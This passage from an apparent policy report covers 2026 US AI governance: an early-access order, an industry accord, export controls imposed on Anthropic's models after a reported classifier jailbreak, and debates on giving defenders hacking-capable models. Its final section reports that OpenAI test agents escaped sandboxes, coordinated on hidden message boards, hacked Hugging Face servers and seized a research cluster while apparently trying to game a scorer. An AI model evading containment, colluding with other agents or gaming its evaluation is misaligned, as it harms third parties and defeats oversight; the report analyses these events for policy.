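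The 30 days in the order come before other trusted partners receive the model, though news reports often describe them as 30 days before public release. The order sets no minimum period between the partners' access and a public launch, so the developer could sell Larch to everyone a day after giving it to a hospital.

The section ends by stipulating that it cannot be read to authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. This restriction applies to publishing models as well as selling them, so the order gives officials no power to stop a developer from releasing weights.

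The order only briefly addresses AI as a target. Its opening policy includes protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, and access to a model is subject to confidentiality and security requirements. But it does not require developers to guard their models' weights to a particular standard or even, as Biden's order did, to report how they guard them.

### The value and cost of a head start

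The order justifies early access by the need to deploy the best technology quickly against threats. Government and defenders should know what a new model can do, and use it to fix weaknesses, before attackers have anything similar. The developer's duty, so far as a voluntary arrangement creates one, is to share knowledge and access. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, a developer must decide whether the risk of releasing a model is acceptable.

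A developer could give the NSA 30 days with a model, learn that it can take over hospital networks, and release it anyway. Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* collects comments on this gap from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. Theo Bearman, one of its researchers, wants the framework to include clear expectations for how companies act on the results. He also warns that outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time developers gave them. Thirty days is close to the 20 business days that the EU's Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations, but the government also wants to use the model for defence during those 30 days.

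The value of the head start depends on how soon attackers get a comparable model. In August, OpenAI described rival open-weight models with cyber abilities as only a few months behind the frontier, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). AISI similarly estimates a gap of four to six months. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said in June that China was "months, if not now weeks" from matching American AI, as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*. The tests of Kimi K3 in July suggest that "weeks" was too pessimistic, at least for writing finished exploits.

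Giving the government the model first can also delay other defenders. If officials use the full 30 days, a bank or hospital may get the model a month later than it otherwise would. If a comparable open model is perhaps five months behind, that month is about a fifth of the time defenders have to prepare. The clearinghouse could make up for some of the delay by distributing patches for flaws that officials find in the meantime.

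In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the AI governance consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) wrote that early access had begun before the framework was ready. De Mooy reported that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 in stages, with two weeks of restricted access, and that roughly 100 organisations had gained early access to models. The government had published neither the criteria for choosing them nor a timetable for the process. De Mooy thought developers cooperated because resisting would probably be worse for them than complying. A 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's leading models under an export-control order in the same period gave other companies a reason to expect this.

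### A framework finished but not published

The administration met its 1 August deadline. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the White House planned to meet with industry the following Tuesday to discuss the framework.

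Semafor reported that the White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. It also relayed a Politico report that the vetting would cover only the top models of American developers and exempt cheaper ones. In September, Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, wrote that open-source developers had largely missed out on a preview. By then, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect AISI's tests of unreleased models.

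De Mooy wrote that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on its assessments. CAISI still joined AISI in July in publishing results on the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, while the order's benchmark for American models remained classified.

By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but no permanent leader. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year and says it had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the administration had recently asked CAISSI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political considerations could alter or suppress findings, while others thought that being closer to the president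 might bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen, but outsiders could check for political interference only if the centre published its results.

### The White House accord of 29 September

Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the end of September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, was among those who reported on it. The one-page document commits each company to four layers of control:

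- Technical controls monitor models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with any problems.

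Order 14409 deals mostly with people who might use a model to hack, whereas the accord's first layer also covers a model that breaks into a system on its own. The accord also applies during training, when the government may not yet have access to the model.

The accord's main weakness is its lack of detail. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies will meet to develop standards. The Illinois law is much more specific about the auditor's independence and what developers must publish. Trump called the accord's approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

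Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the signatories accepted that the measures might later become law. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate policy and report within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the force's vice chair, promised on 4 November to set out within two weeks all the laws that already applied to AI companies. According to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*, he wanted to give the public confidence in the companies and feared that "535 legislators" might otherwise write a rule that killed the industry. Existing laws against hacking and fraud apply to AI companies, but a developer could not learn from a list of them whether the NSA would designate its next model.

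The accord's six signatories agreed to deadlines when they met officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to hold their first board reviews by the same date. An auditor hired on 31 December would have one month before those reviews, so they may show little more than whether the controls exist.

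### Secrecy against published thresholds

The administration has good reason to classify some of the testing. If the NSA published its exact tasks, a developer could train a model to fail them, and foreign agencies could infer which attacks American officials thought possible. A columnist at Semafor makes a broader case for secrecy. He thinks private companies know more about AI safety than the government does, so he regards the review mainly as a head start for officials, not a certificate of safety. What officials learn could be useful for attack as well as defence, and a government would want to keep it private. He also thinks there is not yet much of a testing method to keep secret.

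This defence is plausible if the review only helps officials learn, but weaker if the result decides who may use a model and when. De Mooy accepts that pre-release security review is reasonable and that some technical detail should stay secret. But she wants developers to be able to predict, before they finish training a model, whether it will face review.

De Mooy cites export controls on encryption as a precedent. For decades, the government published the key lengths above which controls applied but kept its assessment methods classified. A company could work out its obligations without knowing how the NSA would try to break its product. For AI, she suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, while the detailed benchmark stays secret.

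A threshold based on computation would be easy to apply but would not measure hacking ability. De Mooy notes that developers can stay under such a limit, and that cheap further training can change what a model does without crossing it. A threshold based on capability would fit the purpose better, but developers cannot know in advance exactly how capable a model will be, as AISI's mistaken prediction about Zero Energy showed. Publishing the threshold would still help, because developers could test for the relevant abilities during training.

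Other questions need even less secrecy. De Mooy wants a maximum review period, reasons for each decision, a right of appeal, and annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, for how long and with what result. Knowing the number of models reviewed probably wouldn't help a hacker. AISI has also published detailed results from its cyber ranges without giving instructions for an attack.

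The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, is concerned that nobody outside the agencies can catch mistakes, because the NSA helps to set the standard and its director decides whether a model meets it. The federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes assessments by federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. These centres could check the NSA's judgement without making the benchmark public, although the extra step would take time out of a short review. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

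Secrecy is hardest to defend in the choice of trusted partners. According to Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that the government's role could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives that worry some basis. The Federation wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, so that a water company could qualify because it supplies a city rather than through personal connections to officials.

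These safeguards matter more if the arrangement is voluntary only in name. Conner calls it a "de facto" licensing system, and Mondaq's lawyers expect that participation may be close to mandatory because companies that decline risk damage to their reputation and national security scrutiny. In that case, the clause against licensing protects developers less than it appears to, because it gives them no way to challenge informal pressure. A formal licensing law would at least have to specify who decides and how to appeal.

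### The case for giving defenders the best models first

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in April about how widely to share models that can hack. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview within Project Glasswing, arguing for a slow and cautious release. OpenAI argued against restricting such systems to a small group of approved partners, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told CNN that access should not be reserved for "the Fortune 50" or other companies that could afford to pay.

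OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives customers different levels of access. As Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) explains, individuals prove their identity online, while companies apply through an OpenAI representative. Customers who also show that they work in cyber defence can apply for higher tiers, which include models such as GPT-5.4-Cyber that refuse fewer requests. GPT-5.4-Cyber can, for instance, examine a compiled program for flaws without its source code. OpenAI may restrict these models where it can't see who is using them or why.

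In April OpenAI announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). Four months later it brought more security firms into a partner programme so that they could build its models into their own products (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). Through these products, a small company can benefit from the models without passing a check or hiring someone who knows how to use them.

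The fullest version of OpenAI's argument is its October blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It describes a "defender's window", a short period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. OpenAI wants governments to help defenders get advanced AI before the same abilities become widely available to attackers. It also wants governments to require developers, companies that host models, businesses that build on them and users to secure the systems they control. These duties would be compulsory, whereas everything in Order 14409 is voluntary for developers. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells the models that it wants defenders to have.

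Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue for going further. They want defenders to train agents specifically to attack, because safeguards do not bind criminals who run open models themselves. Their case starts from the economics of cybercrime. An attacker who fails often can still profit if each attempt is cheap. If c is the cost of an attempt, p the chance of success and v the value of a successful break-in, attacks pay on average when:

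v > c / p

The hacker who attacked online shops in the autumn of 2026 spent just over $4 on models per attempt (c), and about one attempt in twelve succeeded (p), so a successful break-in had to bring in more than $50 on average to cover the cost of the models. Defenders can raise that figure by fixing the flaws that let attacks succeed, and Zhuo and colleagues think only agents that attack the way criminals' agents do can find those flaws on the necessary scale.

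They also answer two objections. The first is that criminals may not adopt unreliable AI. They reply that attackers have long made money with imperfect tools, and the campaigns later in 2026 supported this reply. The second is that AI progress might slow down. They accept that it might, but consider it unsafe to plan on a slowdown.

Zhuo and colleagues propose keeping the attacking agent in an isolated cyber range, recording everything it does, and using its findings to produce patches and train purely defensive agents. Outsiders would receive only the patches and the defensive agents, whereas trusted access, as in OpenAI's programme and Order 14409, lets selected outsiders use the hacking-capable model itself.

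Keeping the agent in a range should spread attack capability less, but only if the range stays closed. OpenAI acknowledges in its blueprint that, in the incident involving Hugging Face, its models escaped controls meant to isolate them during internal cyber tests. Zhuo and colleagues also rely on access controls to keep their agents away from criminals, although they argue earlier in the paper that such controls fail once models spread. The two positions are compatible only if the attacking agent does not leak.

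### How early access can spread attack capability

Each trusted partner adds people, passwords and contractors through whom an attacker could reach the model. If each of n partners has the same independent chance q of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance that at least one does is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 1 percent, P is about 10 percent with 10 partners and about 63 percent with the roughly 100 organisations that De Mooy counted. The true value of q is unknown, and it differs between a careful bank and a careless supplier, but the calculation shows why wider access needs better checks on each member. Anthropic's far smaller programme had its first known breach, through a contractor's credentials, on the day the company announced Mythos.

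Governments and developers have to weigh the danger of such breaches against what defenders achieve with the access. OpenAI says Codex Security, its tool for finding and fixing flaws in code, has helped fix more than 3,000 serious vulnerabilities. Attackers could otherwise have used some of those flaws with or without an AI model. But the figure is OpenAI's own, and it does not show how many of the flaws anyone would have exploited.

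The benefit also depends on whether defenders can act on what a model finds. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's software found 13 security problems on his personal website in about 15 minutes and took another hour to address them. Repairs at a hospital take much longer because staff have to test a patch before installing it on machines that patients depend on. Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns that an organisation with a tight budget and few security staff will not become safer just by getting a powerful model. He wants the government to help such organisations with tools that fit their work, realistic testing, and technical staff to install the tools.

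## The June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models without a licence. It used export controls, which restrict sending sensitive goods and technical knowledge abroad. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

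### The letter and the shutdown

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public and gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for cyber defence.

Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for harmful hacking tasks in a conversation and block the model's answer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities despite these safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

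Senior officials learned of the finding and pressed Anthropic to act. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites Politico's account of tense calls between the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and officials including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director. Amodei did not persuade them, and Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June.

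Lutnick ordered Anthropic to apply for a licence before giving foreign nationals access to the models, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He noted a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. He did not explain what evidence he had. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

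The ban also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this could have kept some of the researchers who might fix the problem away from the model. Anthropic's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

### The exemption and the withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on an attached list and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained offline. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

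Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who used the model, because they knew the organisations on the list but not Fable 5's customers. But the reported jailbreak doesn't explain why Lutnick had restricted Mythos 5, since its users were already selected partners who had no need to get around Fable 5's safeguards.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic made Fable 5 available again on 1 July.

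By then the company had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. Users whose requests it blocked would get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic also announced four commitments to the government, which combined existing work with new proposals:

- Officials would get early access to models that substantially advanced capabilities relevant to national security. They could test the safeguards as well as the model, with help from Anthropic's staff.
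- Anthropic would quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It would also share its threat reports before publication and join the vulnerability clearinghouse set up under the June order.
- It would provide dedicated teams and computing power for joint research.
- It would work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

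Anthropic was also still consulting the government about which Glasswing partners should get Mythos 5 back. It no longer needed a licence to give them access, but officials kept some influence over who could use the model.

### How the letter worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Companies can usually check a published list to see which items need a licence, but BIS can also send an "is-informed" letter telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular item or transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

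Lutnick's letter also covered "deemed exports", in which a foreigner receives controlled technical knowledge inside the United States. If an American chipmaker shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer at its office in Texas, the law treats this as an export to India, so the chipmaker may need a licence. The rule does not apply to foreigners with permanent residence in the United States.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

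The second ground is much narrower than the ban. A French bank and a Canadian engineer also needed permission, though neither worked for Chinese or Russian intelligence. Commerce could argue that a ban limited to a few countries would be easy to evade, because spies do not reveal their employer when they open an account. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the fear about military intelligence some factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

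Lawmakers also questioned the first ground. Four members of Congress from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires for identifying emerging technologies (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). BIS normally consults the State, Defense and Energy departments on licence applications, but Kessler said is-informed letters did not need their formal approval.

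### Why lawyers called the controls new

The United States has restricted exports of software, including encryption tools, for decades. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless uses this history to set out the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and exist to govern capabilities with both civilian and military uses, such as frontier models.

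Lawyers considered it new to treat a model, and remote access to it, as an export. The regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown notes that the letter does not identify an item that would require Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Model weights fit the law more easily, because a company can send them abroad as a file. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have left nearly all of them free to use the models.

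Remote access was the larger legal difficulty. A customer in Toronto sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, but does not receive a copy of the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to such use, which suggests members thought existing law did not cover it.

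Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's possible reply that access amounts to a transfer of the technology, because customers could copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from object code, but the law does not treat giving a foreigner object code as a deemed export. It is hard to see why the possibility of reconstruction should matter for a model if it does not matter for object code.

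The comparison is persuasive when applied to someone who asks Fable 5 a few questions a day, but weaker for companies that collect millions of answers, as Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing. Even so, limits on suspicious bulk use would address copying more precisely than a ban on every foreign user.

Rozenshtein discusses another theory, under which the individual answers are the controlled technology. An answer from Fable 5 might be an export if it gave a foreign hacker information needed to use a cyberweapon that the regulations already control, but a translation or a recipe would not be. To justify cutting off all foreign access on this theory, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate the dangerous answers from the rest. The legal question would then depend largely on how well the safeguards worked, which is disputed.

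### The AI Diffusion Rule and the customer's lawsuit

The government had tried once before to apply export controls to AI models. The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in its last days in January 2025. The rule placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time and limited how much computing power most countries could import. In May 2025, before the rule's main obligations took effect, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding it.

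| | AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Letter to Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What needed a licence | Exports of closed-model weights | Foreign access to two named models |
| How a developer could tell | A published threshold of 10^26 training operations | A private letter after release |
| Treatment of allies | Preferential treatment for 18 close allies | The same ban as for every other country |

The rule had the weaknesses of any compute threshold, and allies outside the preferred group resented it, but a company could work out before training whether its model would qualify. After June 2026, developers had no comparable way to know whether their next model might be banned.

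On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American software company, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive. The company had built its platform on Fable 5 and employed people in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which a separate law on emergency economic powers protects from certain restrictions.

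Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, while the suit was still pending. This gave Legion most of what it had asked for, and courts often dismiss a case when the challenged order no longer exists. The case therefore appears not to have settled whether access to a model is an export.

### The government's case for intervening

The government's strongest argument is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model. Anthropic had kept Mythos 5 from the public because of its hacking ability, and only the safeguards made Fable 5 suitable for general release. If users could get past those safeguards, Anthropic would in effect have given some of that ability to anyone who opened an account, and a faulty filter could become a national-security problem within hours.

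Trump's adviser David Sacks gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports his claim that Amodei refused. An unnamed White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". If that is right, officials tried persuasion first but allowed very little time for it.

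Kessler denied suspicions that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the decision. He said it followed from the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI was responsible for such assessments. The Commerce Department published no such evaluation of Fable 5 with its decision. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the versions of its safeguards from before and after the change and considered both "extraordinarily strong". Strong safeguards can still have one serious gap, but if Anthropic's summary is accurate, it makes the decision to withdraw the model worldwide harder to explain.

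Anthropic was also still fighting the Pentagon's supply chain label in court. The administration said the export controls were unrelated to that dispute, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly linked the two, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). His remarks do not prove that the security concern was a pretext, but because Commerce applied no published standard, outsiders had no good way to tell whether the controls were a technical judgement or a punishment.

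### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed no ability unique to Fable 5. In its tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one exploit that was demonstrated. If this is right, the ban did little to keep that ability from Chinese intelligence, which could have got the same results from Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model.

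Anthropic distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a range of them. It wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, although outside testers, including AISI and the US government, had helped it search for weaknesses before the release. Anthropic had also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so someone who got slightly past them might reach only ordinary defensive work. Anthropic thinks this is what happened here.

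Anthropic warned that developers would have to stop releasing new models if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall them. AISI had managed to bypass the safeguards of every system it tested up to December 2025, so the warning is credible. A government that intervenes over failed safeguards needs some measure of how serious a failure is. After the shutdown, Anthropic proposed four criteria, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others:

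- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already widely available.
- Breadth: how many different attack tasks it works for.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort someone needs to turn it into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily others can find or obtain the technique.

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two criteria. It could still score high on the last two, since a trivial jailbreak can also be easy to use and to find. The criteria alone would not settle the dispute, because the government and Anthropic disagreed about the facts as well as the standard. Applying them would at least require both sides to say what the jailbreak enabled. Developers also benefit from a scale that makes most of their failures look minor, so an outside body would be a better judge of the scores.

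Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and wants a law with a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had called for such a power, with protections against political favouritism, in an essay earlier in June. The rapid hearing in the FRONTIER Act would provide part of this process. Because a serious jailbreak could do damage before the process finishes, a law could allow an immediate but short suspension, with written reasons and a quick review of the evidence.

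Kessler favoured using existing powers. He told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the path in the June order. That gave developers a strong reason to take part in the order's voluntary review. But Anthropic had been working with the government before the release and still faced the ban, so taking part may not protect a company.

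### When defenders ask the same questions

A programmer who maintains a hospital's appointment system might ask Fable 5 to find and fix flaws in the code. A criminal who had obtained the same code could make a nearly identical request, and the list of flaws the model returned would help either of them.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that a cybersecurity researcher who had reviewed Amazon's findings thought the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that normal defenders would ask. That supports Anthropic's view that the work was routine, but it does not settle whether Fable 5 should have done it, because attackers also need to find flaws before they can exploit them. Writing a working exploit is closer to an attack, but defenders also do this to check whether a flaw is dangerous and whether a patch works.

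Stricter classifiers therefore also hinder defenders. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The hospital programmer would get an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8, which might miss a flaw that Fable 5 would have found. Identity checks can separate defenders from attackers better than a classifier can.

Lutnick's letter restricted access by nationality, not by whether a user was an attacker or a defender. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a security team in London could not. Because Anthropic shut the models down for everyone, partners who had been using Mythos 5 to protect American infrastructure lost access to it for two weeks.

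### Access that another government can revoke

Users in allied countries lost the models at the same moment, without warning or any way to regain access. France's president said publicly that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Axios that the ban undermined the administration's own programme to promote American AI exports (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

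Woodward and Rogoyski make the fullest argument about what this means for other countries' security. They think defenders will increasingly need the best models to keep up with attackers who use AI. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind such models, so nearly every other country depends on one of the two. The June 2026 controls showed that a government can withdraw access within days, even from its allies.

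The loss may also fall only on defenders, because criminals can still use stolen accounts or open-weight models. In a war or a trade dispute, a country could lose its best tools for defence while its attackers kept tools nearly as good. A government could also restore access selectively, as Lutnick did on 26 June, and ask for political concessions in return.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States controlled GPS and could deny it to others in a crisis, so Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Few countries could build their own frontier AI. The cost of hardware and energy for a final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much.

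They therefore advise most countries not to try to train frontier models. Their main proposals are cheaper:

- Governments should list the loss of model access in national risk registers, and organisations should have at least two suppliers, preferably in different countries.
- Operators of critical systems should keep an open-weight model on their own hardware and regularly practise switching to it. A country could build the computing capacity for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.
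- Allies should negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions, as they do for supplies of energy and defence equipment.
- The United States and China should keep access open for allied cyber agencies and operators of critical infrastructure even when they restrict everyone else.

The local fallback needs hardware as well as a downloaded model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, far more than a small hospital could manage, so countries would have to share the hardware. Guarantees between allies would cost less, but a government that fears an imminent attack might break them. The exemption for allied defenders seems the most practical proposal, because Lutnick's list for Mythos 5 already worked similarly for American organisations.

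One objection is that export controls on AI will fail, as American controls on encryption did in the 1990s when the software spread. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that controls can fail slowly, and a country could suffer real harm if it went months without the best models. Another objection is that AI's hacking ability may level off, in which case older models would be good enough for longer. Woodward and Rogoyski would welcome that but think it unwise to rely on it.

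The June shutdown is limited evidence for Woodward and Rogoyski's argument. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, other capable models remained available, and they do not identify an attack that succeeded because a defender had lost access. They describe the dependence as a growing danger rather than an immediate one because most intrusions still exploit basic security failings. A small country with little money would gain more today from patching its hospitals' computers than from buying chips.

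They also consider that the episode may have been an aberration, since the government reversed itself within weeks and American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. They respond that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. Kessler's warning to other developers two weeks after the withdrawal gives this response some support.

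## The Hugging Face intrusion: a developer's own agents as the attackers

The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 because it feared what outsiders might do with them. The next month, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Neither outsiders nor OpenAI staff had directed the attack, and OpenAI discovered its role only after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

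### The test and the intrusion

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. The agents in the intrusion ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers, and on a research model that it never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, as AISI does when it measures a model's full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access.

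The agents had begun to get around these limits two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in May agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another on an internal service they shared, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed both kinds of activity in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents overloaded the shared service and it failed. The security team rebuilt it, which also erased the notes, and testing resumed on 7 July.

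The next day an agent set up a new message board. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, out of tens of thousands in the test. Those agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They found Hugging Face users' login credentials publicly exposed online and combined them with previously unknown flaws. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of the company's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of internal data.

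Most of the tasks the agents discussed on the board may have been impossible. Ninety-three percent of them were among the 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents quickly found a way to produce the hidden text without solving the tasks. But in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the text. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described the attack as an attempt to steal solutions, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

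Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. When its staff tried to analyse the attackers' commands with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff used an open-weight model on their own servers. The company announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents, which by then had also taken control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed this publicly a day later.

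METR's investigation is the best outside check on this account, but it was narrow. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the missed warnings or OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR writes that the report points out any cut that is important to its conclusions. The figures of 1,200 and 700 are estimates because the investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

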